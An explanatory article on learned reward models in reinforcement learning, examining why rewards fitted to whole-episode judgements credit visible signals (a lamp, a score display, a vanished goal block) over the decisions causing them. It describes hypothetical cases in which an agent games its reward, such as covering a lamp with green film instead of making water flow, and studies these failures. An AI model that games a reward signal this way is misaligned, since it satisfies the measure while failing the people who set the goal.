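# Why learned rewards credit visible consequences instead of the decisions that caused them

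## What does a reward model have to work out from a judgement on a whole episode?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that somebody has to supply. In a video game, it can be the score. Most of what people want from a machine has no ready-made number, so engineers often ask people to judge what the program did and then train a second program, called a reward model, on their judgements. The reward model supplies the reward during training in place of the people.

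A person gives one mark to a whole episode, or to a whole stretch of it, while the reward model outputs a number for every step. Fitting the model therefore divides one judgement among many steps, with nothing to specify how. Often most of the reward ends up on something visible near the end (a lamp that turns green, a score that changes, an answer that looks right), and little or none on the earlier decision that caused it. This can be harmless, but sometimes it changes what the trained program tries to do.

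### The terms, and a valve

The *agent* is the program that learns. At each step its surroundings are in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and it then receives a *reward* and faces a new state. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, a state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Agents often see less than the full state, and what they see is called an *observation*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve choosing at random with fixed probabilities. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states (or observations) and actions in it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory.

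As a toy example, suppose an episode has ten steps. At step 1 the agent either opens a valve or skips it. Water flows with probability 0.9 if the agent opens the valve and 0.2 if it doesn't. Nothing else happens until step 10, when a lamp shows green if water is flowing and stays dark if it isn't. A person then judges the whole episode. Assume for now that they want water and trust the lamp, so they mark the episode good if the lamp is green and bad if it is dark. Step 1 is the *decision step*, the step at which an action changed the chance of the outcome. The lamp is a *visible consequence*, a later observation that shows, or seems to show, how things turned out.

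Count a good episode as a return of 1 and a bad one as 0. The *value* of a state is the return one can expect from there onwards under a given policy. For an agent that opens the valve half the time, the value at the start is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Opening is worth 0.9, so its advantage is 0.35, and skipping comes out at −0.35. At steps 2 to 9 nothing the agent does matters, and every action there has an advantage of zero. (The word has a rival sense. Cichosz (1995), in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, describes an algorithm that measures advantage against the best action, and on that scale opening would score 0 and skipping −0.7.)

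Both quantities depend on the policy. If the agent always opened the valve, the value at the start would be 0.9 and opening the valve would have an advantage of zero, even though it would cause the water just as much as before.

### The credit assignment problem

An agent rewarded only at step 10 still has to find out that step 1 was the one that counted. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem is how to divide the credit among them. Sutton's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), took up the part that concerns time. Cichosz, citing the dissertation, defines temporal credit assignment as assigning credit or blame for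 an overall outcome to each action, including actions taken long before anyone could observe the outcome. Structural credit assignment is the separate problem of determining which internal part of the learner, such as a weight in a neural network, deserves the credit.

*Credit* is the share of an outcome that one attributes to a single step or action. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen paraphrases of this idea from recent papers and find that they all come back to Minsky's question. The mathematics is less settled. They treat credit as a measure of an action's influence over an outcome and list many such measures, but decline to say which is right. Most algorithms simply use values as the measure.

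The problem is harder for a reward model than for the agent. The agent receives a reward of known size at a definite step, while the person's mark on an episode isn't tied to any step.

### Fitting a score

*Trajectory-level feedback* is one score or one comparison for a whole trajectory or clip, with no scores for individual steps. People use it mostly for practical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a person asked to score every state and action might refuse because the task seems endless, or take too long to do it. Users who have to rate every screen of an interface may also grow impatient and give it lower ratings as a result.

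Where the feedback is a score, the usual method is least squares. Write $G_i$ for the score of episode $i$, and $r_\theta(s,a)$ for the reward that the model gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The fit adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big( G_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \Big)^2 .$$

The formula requires only that the rewards along each trajectory add up to its score, so it does not specify where in the episode the reward should fall.

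Efroni and colleagues assume that an episode's score is a sum of hidden rewards plus some noise, which turns the problem into ordinary regression. For each episode, one counts how often each state-action pair occurred. The score is then roughly the sum of the unknown rewards, each multiplied by its pair's count, so one can estimate the rewards from enough episodes. One episode is not enough, because many different sets of rewards could add up to the same score. More episodes help only to the extent that their contents differ. If two events always occur together, the data determine the sum of their rewards but not how much each contributes.

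With neural networks, the same idea is called *return decomposition*. A model is trained to predict a trajectory's return from its steps, and its per-step outputs are then used as the reward. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren et al., 2021) reduces the computation this takes for long episodes. Instead of adding up the outputs for all $T$ steps, it adds up those for a small random sample of $K$ steps and multiplies the sum by $T/K$, which gives the right total on average. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) applies the same loss to conversation, where the score is a single annotation of the whole dialogue.

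Suppose the agent opens the valve in a good episode, the green lamp lights, and the rewards must add up to 1. A reward model can fit this episode perfectly by assigning 1 to the green lamp, 1 to opening the valve, or a tenth to each of the ten steps. Over many episodes, the model that rewards the lamp fits better, because the lamp sometimes stays dark after the agent opens the valve.

### Fitting a comparison

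People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method on this. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare. The reward model $\hat r$ then has to predict the choice from its own per-step rewards. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the clips, $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for "the person prefers the first", and $o_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation and action at step $t$:

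$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who proposed it in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise choices. It uses the difference between the two clips' total rewards to predict which one the person will prefer, in a similar way to how the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the totals are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, it predicts that the person will prefer that clip about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 raises that to about 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and pairs marked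 incomparable are left out. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the person answers at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

A comparison constrains the rewards even less than a score does. It depends only on the difference between two totals, and adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips leaves that difference unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to average zero. Moving reward from one step of a clip to another also leaves the difference unchanged. They note in a footnote that summing rewards without discounting amounts to assuming the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip.

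A clip cut from the last seconds of the valve episode would show the lamp but not the valve, so no judgement of it could assign reward to a decision that the clip leaves out. Despite what the formula leaves open, the method taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots from judgements on less than one per cent of their behaviour, using between half an hour and five hours of human time per task.

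Both formulas also assume that a judgement is a sum over steps, but some sensible judgements aren't. Suppose a person marks an episode good only if the agent opened the valve at step 1 and the lamp went green at step 10. A reward for the valve plus a reward for the lamp can't match that rule for all four combinations of valve and lamp, unless the observation at step 10 also records what the agent did at step 1.

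### Reward and credit are different things

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward belongs on outcomes, so a reward model that rewards the lamp has not necessarily gone wrong. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, and not for taking pieces or holding the centre of the board, since an agent rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The designer uses the reward to specify what should be done, and the learning algorithm has to find out how to do it. Textbooks keep repeating this point, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

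The valve example shows how an algorithm does this job. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) contrasts the conventional approach, which compares each prediction with the final outcome, with temporal-difference methods, which compare each prediction with the next one. Suppose that only the green lamp gives a reward, of 1, and that the agent's state records whether the valve is open. Once its predictions are accurate, an agent that opens the valve half the time expects 0.55 at the start. If it opens the valve, the prediction rises by 0.35 to 0.9, which strengthens the habit of opening. If it skips, the prediction falls by the same amount. The prediction then stays the same from step 2 to step 9. When the valve is open, a green lamp gives 0.1 more than predicted and a dark one gives 0.9 less, and these differences average out to zero, so opening the valve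 gets the credit even though all of the reward is on the lamp.

Some current systems do not try to trace an outcome to the steps that caused it. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate a computer, gives each attempt at a task one overall reward, compares it with the rewards of a group of eight attempts at the same goal, and assigns the same resulting advantage to every step of the attempt. The framework also scores each step separately, but those scores enter the reward only as an average. Opening the valve at step 1 and idling at step 5 would therefore receive the same advantage, and only a comparison across many attempts could distinguish them.

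### The wrong time and the wrong thing

Two faults are easy to run together here. Reward can sit at the wrong time, or it can sit on the wrong thing.

Suppose that reward comes late but the totals are right. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that moving reward around within episodes doesn't change which policies are best, provided that every trajectory keeps its total. Reward functions with the same totals are *return-equivalent*. For example, one could give 0.9 when the valve opens, then add 0.1 if the lamp is green or subtract 0.9 if it is dark. The totals are still 1 and 0, but the speed of learning can change a great deal. The paper also proves that with temporal-difference learning, the number of updates needed to correct the agent's estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

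So reward at the wrong time mainly slows learning, but it can also change which action is best, because many algorithms discount, meaning they count later rewards for less. Suppose opening the valve at step 1 carries a penalty of 0.3 and raises the chance of water at step 10 by 0.7. Without discounting, opening it is worthwhile. But if each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, the gain is worth only about 0.27 at step 1, and the agent does better by leaving the valve closed.

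Rewarding the wrong thing is a different problem, because the totals themselves can be wrong. Suppose one model rewards water and another rewards a green lamp. As long as the lamp is green exactly when water flows, both models give every episode the same total, so no record of past episodes can distinguish them. But suppose the agent can also reach a sheet of green film. An episode with the film over the lamp and no water earns 0 from the water model and 1 from the lamp model. An agent trained on the lamp model therefore has a reason to use the film, and further training will only make it better at doing so.

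## Do learned rewards really attach to visible consequences?

A learned reward is a function, so researchers can give it inputs and see what it rewards. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. At the time, most researchers judged a reward model by watching an agent trained on it, but if that agent fails, either the reward or the training could be the cause. As far as Michaud and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used the tools for looking inside neural networks on reward functions.

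They relied mainly on two tools, saliency maps and hand-made pictures. A saliency map shows how strongly the reward responds to each part of the picture that the model receives. From the map, one can guess what the model computes, then test the guess with hand-made pictures, including some that would never occur in the environment.

### A reward for a missing block

In their simplest environment, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block. A coin flip puts the block in the top left or bottom right corner at the start of each episode. The true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the block, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives two greyscale pictures of 11 by 11 pixels, one from before the move and one from after it. The environment's own code finds the goal in the first picture and checks in the second whether the agent is on top of it.

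The learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. This was odd because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it, so the second picture no longer shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a different rule, giving 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules always agreed in training, since a block disappeared only when the agent covered it.

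Three hand-made inputs supported the guess. With no goal blocks anywhere, the model predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a block in each corner and the agent newly arrived on one of them, the prediction was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many blocks, it was a large negative number. So the model had learned to reward an empty corner, which is a reliable sign of success only as long as nothing else removes blocks.

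Michaud and colleagues then tested the same model in a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a block in both corners. The model gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time. These values are far from the true rewards of 1 and 0, but agents trained on them got almost exactly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. This is probably because covering one block still leaves fewer blocks in view than covering none, so reaching a goal still gave the highest reward.

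Michaud and colleagues say that learned rewards can "get lucky" in this way, and they describe a case where the learned reward would fail. Suppose the environment contains an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, for a true return of 0. They didn't build this environment, so the failure is a prediction, but it follows directly from the rule the model had learned.

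### The score on the screen

Michaud and colleagues also tested reward models for two Atari games, in which the true reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. The models receive the four latest game frames. They blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The position of the ball mattered most in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game.

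Both games display a score, but only the Seaquest model relies on it to predict the reward. In Seaquest the display changes at the same step as the reward, and the model doesn't have to recognise digits because any change in those pixels means a point. In Breakout the display changes one step later, which is too late to help predict the reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest predictions became noisy and the Breakout predictions stayed the same.

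They then trained agents on the true and the learned rewards for 10 million steps and measured how much true reward each agent earned. The reward models had all learned from screens that showed the score.

| Game | Score on screen | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
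| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the score gone, the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward lost about a quarter of its return, but the agent trained on the true reward lost nearly half, presumably because the agents themselves had been using the display. The Breakout model, which depended on something sensible, did no better relative to the true reward than the Seaquest model did. So a saliency map can show that a reward depends on a mere sign, such as the score, without showing that the dependence does any damage.

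Michaud and colleagues draw much the same lesson. Their tools treat every change in the reward as equally important, but only some changes affect an agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change that behaviour completely, while multiplying all rewards by the same positive number has no effect on it. A follow-up, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), presents a way to remove differences that don't affect behaviour before plotting a reward. This made many learned rewards much simpler to read, but some of the poorer ones remained hard to understand.

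These experiments have a larger limit. Every model learned from a true reward for each step, so no judgement had to be divided among steps, and ambiguity about timing can't explain the results. The experiments show that a model given the exact timing of rewards can still attach them to the wrong thing, a visible sign, though at the right time.

The late score in Breakout suggests that judgements on whole clips would make the problem worse. With per-step labels, the model couldn't use the score display to predict reward because the display was one step late. A whole-clip label wouldn't prevent this, since the clip's total is the same wherever in the clip the model assigns the reward, except for points scored right at the edge. Christiano and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in 2017. They blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games because a model could in theory use it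 to infer the reward trivially. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, and they stopped episodes from ending when a simulated robot fell over, since the ending would have revealed information about the task. These precautions were sensible, but because of them we can't tell from the best-known experiment on learning from comparisons whether its reward models would have relied on the score.

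### One total for a whole episode

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) used least squares to fit reward models to the total reward of each trajectory. They then compared the models' per-step outputs with the true per-step rewards, which were not used in training. A program, rather than human judges, supplied the totals.

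In their Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The state includes the agent's position but no information about the key. In the Charger task, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone earns a reward equal to its current charge. The agent therefore has to balance time spent charging against time spent collecting.

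A reward model that receives only the current position can't get this right, because it must give the same reward for the treasure whether or not the agent has the key. A reward model for the judge who wants both an opened valve and a green lamp has the same problem. On the Key task, the position-only model's mean squared error on the totals was 7.764. Early and colleagues also tried models with an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary from one step to the next. Their best design reduced the error on the totals to 0.391 and the error on individual steps from 0.011 to 0.001. They had limited its memory to two numbers so that they could plot it, and the plotted points separated neatly into moments with the key and moments without it. On the Charger task, the learned reward for being in the treasure zone rose with the charge, as it should.

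In the Key task, the model attached the reward to the treasure, the later event, and used the visit to the key zone only as a condition. This was correct, because the program rewarded the treasure too. Few other answers would have fit the data, since the total depends on how many steps the agent spends in the treasure zone, and a single reward for picking up the key couldn't reproduce that. So whole-episode labels can be enough for a model to find the steps that earned the reward. But the conditions were favourable. The scores were exact, each task had several thousand varied trajectories, and Early and colleagues knew in advance that the model's memory was large enough.

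Even under these conditions, another LSTM model predicted the totals well but the individual steps badly. It predicts only the running total and derives each step's reward by subtracting one prediction from the next. On the Key task, it had the lowest error of any model on the totals, at 0.360. Its average error on individual steps was 0.010, almost as bad as that of the model with no memory, though this figure varied a lot between repeats. A good fit to the judgements is therefore weak evidence that the rewards within an episode are right.

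In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit all the choices by rewarding red. They built simulated tasks in which colour and size were linked like this, then swapped the colours for the test. When they also gave the model a short written reason for each choice, it was up to 1.5 times as accurate under such shifts as the methods they compared it with.

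This is good evidence that rewards learned from trajectory comparisons attach to whatever visible feature happens to correlate with the preferred choice. It is less direct evidence about consequences, because the colour of a box isn't a result of anything the robot did and is visible throughout the clip.

### Importance weights and turning points

If a reward model had a way of marking which moments mattered, it might pick out the decisions by itself. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave their model such a way. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, produces two numbers for each step of a clip. One is a reward, which depends on everything up to that step. The other is an importance weight, which depends on the whole clip. The model predicts the person's choice from the weighted sum

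$$\sum_t w_t \, \hat r_t .$$

Kim and colleagues made the choices themselves. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. They plotted the weight and the reward for a successful clip and a failed one. The weight spikes as the robot turns right towards the goal in the successful clip, and as it flips over in the failed one. The turn looks very much like a decision step, but the flip is a visible consequence of whatever the robot did wrong before it. The reward rises as the robot gets close to the goal and falls when it flips.

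The spike at the turn doesn't reliably show that the model found the decision. Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the comparisons and train the agent on the rewards alone, so any credit the weights give to the turn never reaches the agent. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that the weights are hard to interpret, since they too come from labels on whole clips. In a robot task that Gao and colleagues plotted, the Preference Transformer's rewards varied over the clip but were still far from the true ones.

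The method did help agents learn. On four maze datasets, agents trained on its rewards scored 49.35 on average, against 24.29 with an LSTM reward, 20.16 with a reward that depended only on the current state and action, and 58.79 with the true reward. The gap was small on easier tasks, in which a robot arm lifts or moves objects (74.66, against 68.69 with the LSTM reward and 72.81 with the reward without memory). Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips. The reward without memory failed at this because it couldn't count rotations. The lesson of the Key task therefore also applies to human judgements.

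### Flat and noisy rewards

Gao and colleagues examined the standard kind of reward model, which Christiano and colleagues introduced. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with a hand-written true reward for every step. When the robot had to close a box, the true reward varied a great deal over a clip while the learned reward stayed almost flat. They found nearly the same when the robot had to turn a dial.

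For a third task, unplugging a peg, they counted how often each size of reward occurred. More than 40 per cent of the steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the standard model gave most steps a reward of around 0.4 to 0.5. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for their own method, which gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert's demonstration. However, this measure ignores order, so shuffling the rewards among the steps would not change it. The plotted curves are better evidence of flatness, but there are only a few.

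Gao and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry formula, because they say the fit stops pushing two clips apart once the preferred one has the higher total. The push actually fades gradually, since it is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. It is down to about 0.05 when the preferred clip leads by 3. But in a clip of 100 steps, that lead requires an average difference of only 0.03 per step, so a model can still predict the choices very well with rewards that hardly vary within either clip.

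How much does this matter to the agent? It depends on the task. With 200 comparisons, agents trained on the standard reward closed the box in 2.0 per cent of attempts, against 41.2 per cent with the method of Gao and colleagues. For the dial the figures were 44.0 and 48.4 per cent, even though the standard reward was nearly flat there as well. (Their method also had the benefit of one expert demonstration, so the gap isn't entirely due to better placement of the reward.)

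Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, report noisy rewards, whereas Gao and colleagues report flat ones. Wang and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons made by AI models instead of people, then used the coefficient $R^2$ to measure how well they matched the true rewards step by step. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the learned reward does no better than guessing the average at every step, and a negative value means it does worse. The baseline was an existing method in which a model that handles both images and text compares pictures of the robot. Its rewards scored 0.37 for inserting a peg, −0.61 for pressing a button and −4.72 for opening a door. PRIMT scored 0.56, 0.87 and 0.64 on the same tasks.

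Some of that gap may come from the labels, because the reference method also made more wrong comparisons. A cleaner test is to remove only the component of PRIMT that makes small edits to a preferred trajectory to make it worse and adds the edited copies to the training data, while labelling ordinary pairs the same way. For stacking cubes, $R^2$ then falls from 0.78 to −2.28. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to assign reward to single steps even if they capture the preferences between trajectories.

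$R^2$, however, penalises every departure from the benchmark's reward, including harmless ones. For example, a return-equivalent reward given mostly for opening the valve would score badly when compared step by step with a reward for the green lamp. A low $R^2$ therefore shows that the learned reward falls in different places from the benchmark's, but not whether it is delayed, spread over several steps, or attached to the wrong thing.

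According to *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), such errors come from having too few comparisons, and enough data would fix them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the noise in its results to comparing full trajectories, and suggests that shorter segments would solve the problem. That is a hypothesis, and a short segment may leave out the decision that caused the consequence.

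### Rewards on what comes before

Christiano and colleagues report contrary evidence. On their simulated robot tasks, they replaced the human labeller with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. After 1,400 comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it gives the agent more useful guidance along the way. They write that the procedure rewards all behaviours that are "typically followed by high reward".

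If this is right, a learned reward can credit what leads up to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The robot clips were only 15 to 60 steps long, and within such a short clip, a good posture and the fast movement that follows it will usually appear together. The comparison doesn't show which of them caused the preference, so the model can learn to reward either one.

The evidence is thin, though. Christiano and colleagues introduce their explanation with the word "perhaps", and they infer it from how well the agents did, without plotting the rewards. The true reward in these tasks also depends on positions, distances and speeds at each moment, so there was no long gap between a decision and its result. In the game Enduro, the learned reward also beat the true one, but Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the human labellers, who tended to reward any progress towards passing another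 car.

Some later results are consistent with this. In Kim and colleagues' maze, the reward rises before the robot reaches the goal. In a task by Early and colleagues, a simulated spacecraft had to land, wait on the pad, then take off again and hover. Agents trained on their best learned reward did better than agents given the true reward and full information about the waiting time, especially when hovering. Early and colleagues suspect that some of the model's errors may have helped. They also suggest that the agent could use the model's memory more easily than the true count of steps on the pad, an explanation that would have nothing to do with where the reward fell.

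### Three patterns, unequally documented

Learned rewards therefore don't always attach to the visible consequence. Sometimes they attach to what comes before it, and sometimes they spread over the whole episode.

Michaud and colleagues give the most convincing single demonstration of reward attaching to the consequence, because they identified the rule that their model had learned and then confirmed it with inputs they made themselves. But they had per-step labels. Early and colleagues had only totals and also found reward on the late event, but in their task it belonged there. None of these studies tests the situation in the valve example. That would mean training a reward model on judgements of whole episodes, in which an early decision and a late sign do not always occur together, and then checking which of the two it rewards. Hwang and colleagues come closest, but they used colour in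 place of a consequence.

The finding that learned rewards are smeared or noisy has the most measurements behind it, from two separate teams and about a dozen robot tasks. Both teams were also proposing a fix, and both judged correctness against the benchmark's own reward, although many other ways of dividing the same total reward would serve an agent equally well. The evidence that learned rewards credit antecedents consists of a cautious remark, a few plotted curves and some agents that did unexpectedly well.

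Nearly all of these measurements also come from artificial labels. Kim and colleagues compared a program's choices with human choices on the same clips and found that they often disagreed, partly because the program ignored things like which way the robot was heading. Results with artificial labels may therefore be a poor guide to results with human ones.

Audits from 2026 have mostly shifted to language models. *reward-lens* (2026) is an open-source library for tracing which internal parts of a reward model raise or lower its score. Its validation covered two production models, with about 695 pairs of answers each. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a program that learns to explain a reward model's scores from how they change when someone edits an answer. It also reviews earlier findings that reward models rely on superficial features that have little or nothing to do with an answer's quality.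 Those findings are consistent with the empty corner and the Seaquest score. But these tools are for models that give a finished answer a single score, so they are better at revealing rewards for the wrong thing than rewards given at the wrong time.

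## Why does fitting the data favour the consequence over the cause?

Engineers fit a reward model only to predict the judgements. Neither least squares nor the Bradley-Terry formula includes information about which event caused which. The fitted model therefore rewards a decision only if it helps to predict the judgement, and a visible consequence usually predicts it better. The figures below for the valve and the lamp come from invented examples, not experiments.

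### Screening off

In the original example, the agent opens the valve half the time, the lamp is green exactly when water flows, and the person marks an episode 1 if the lamp is green and 0 if it is dark. Suppose the model gives a reward of $a$ for opening the valve, $b$ for a green lamp, and a constant $c$ in every episode. If the agent skips the valve and the lamp is dark, the mark is 0, so an exact fit requires $c = 0$. If the agent opens the valve and the lamp is dark, the mark is still 0, so $a = 0$. If the agent skips the valve and the lamp is green, the mark is 1, so $b = 1$. These weights also fit the case where the agent opens the valve and the lamp is green, so they are the only weights with zero error.

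A model that could reward only the valve would do much worse. Its best predictions are 0.9 after opening and 0.2 after skipping, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.125. Guessing the average label every time gives about 0.25, so the valve removes about half of the error, while the lamp removes all of it. Once the consequence is known, the earlier cause adds nothing to the prediction of the label, which is called *screening off*.

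Fitting the reward to comparisons gives the same result. Suppose the person prefers the episode with the green lamp 95 per cent of the time, and picks at random when the lamps match. A reward of 2.9 for a green lamp and 0 for the valve reproduces these probabilities. When the lamps match but the valves differ, the person chooses each episode equally often, so any nonzero reward for the valve would make the predictions worse.

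Fitting reaches that result only at the end. When the lamps differ, the valve was open in 82 per cent of the green episodes and 11 per cent of the dark ones. If both rewards start at zero, the first adjustments therefore raise the valve's reward 0.71 times as fast as the lamp's, and later adjustments remove that reward. If training stops early, the model will still assign some reward to the valve.

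Now suppose the person inspects the pipe and marks the episode by whether water really flowed. The model's only inputs are the valve's position and a lamp that is right about the flow 95 per cent of the time.

| Valve | Lamp | Share of episodes | Chance that water flowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | green | 43.0% | 0.994 |
| open | dark | 7.0% | 0.321 |
| skipped | green | 11.5% | 0.826 |
| skipped | dark | 38.5% | 0.013 |

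The lamp no longer screens off the valve completely. Even when the lamp is green, water is more likely if the agent opened the valve. But the least-squares fit still assigns more reward to a green lamp (about 0.76) than to opening the valve (about 0.22).

Fitting the data favours the lamp because the lamp changes the odds of water more than the valve does. Opening the valve raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. Seeing a green lamp instead of a dark one multiplies them by 19 × 19, or 361. By this measure, the lamp outweighs the valve whenever it is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. A factor of 36 is large for a single decision, and an even less accurate instrument would outweigh a decision with a weaker effect.

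This doesn't have to mislead the agent. Opening the valve earns 0.22 directly, and it makes a green lamp 63 percentage points more likely, which is worth another 0.48. The total is 0.70, which is exactly how much opening the valve raises the chance of water. The split between valve and lamp starts to matter when something other than water can change the lamp.

### When the labels leave the choice open

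Suppose instead that an open valve always gives a green lamp and a skipped valve never does. The labels then determine only the sum of the two rewards, as the first section explained. Michaud and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the dashboard brake indicator comes on whenever a human driver brakes, and a reward model learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. The indicator doesn't cause the driver to brake, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the actual cause.

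Some of this freedom is harmless, and a result from 1999 identifies which part. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if the agent doesn't discount. This is *potential shaping*. Without discounting, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus as the agent passes through a state, so over a whole episode everything cancels except the potentials of the last and first states. If those are zero, the total stays the same.

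In the valve example, the original reward is 1 for the green lamp, and the potential is 0.9 while the valve is open and the episode is still running, and 0 otherwise. Shaping then gives the return-equivalent reward from the first section, which rewards opening the valve in advance and corrects the sum when the lamp shows the result. Other potentials split the reward differently between these two steps.

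Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. They also traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that don't have this form. For example, if an agent got a plain bonus for each opening and could also close the valve, it would open and close it repeatedly to collect the bonus. With a potential, the agent loses the bonus each time it closes the valve. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online lecture notes, notes that this second result relies on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work weakened. It also cites a finding that adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates gives the same benefit as shaping.

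*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what unlimited feedback would leave undetermined. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a true reward, comparisons of complete trajectories determine that reward, except that it can be altered by potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and it can take any value on steps the agent can never reach. Exact scores leave the same freedom, except that the starting potential must be zero.

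These two gaps correspond to the two faults described in the first section. Potential shaping only changes when the reward arrives. Rewards on unreachable steps have no effect during training, but they can put reward on the wrong thing if the surroundings change, for example if a sheet of green film is left beside the lamp. Skalse and colleagues write that in very different surroundings the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

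Comparing clips of behaviour would show which step earned the reward. If the person could compare clips of every length, including a single step against nothing, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step. But this requires the person to judge each clip only by the true rewards inside it. Someone who prefers a clip of the valve opening because water will follow is judging it by what happens afterwards. The theorem also requires unlimited data. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much the clips differ in reward. Without mistakes, the choices reveal only how the clips rank, which isn't enough to decide which risks are worth taking.

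An unreliable link between cause and consequence removes most of the freedom in how a model can divide the reward between them. In the original example, the valve and the lamp disagree in 15 per cent of episodes. In 5 per cent the agent opened the valve and the lamp stayed dark, and in 10 per cent the agent skipped the valve and the lamp went green anyway. A model with one fixed reward for each event then has only one best fit, which assigns the reward to whichever event the label tracks. If the model's input at step 10 also includes whether the valve is open, the model can still reward opening the valve in advance, but it has to subtract that reward when the lamp stays dark.

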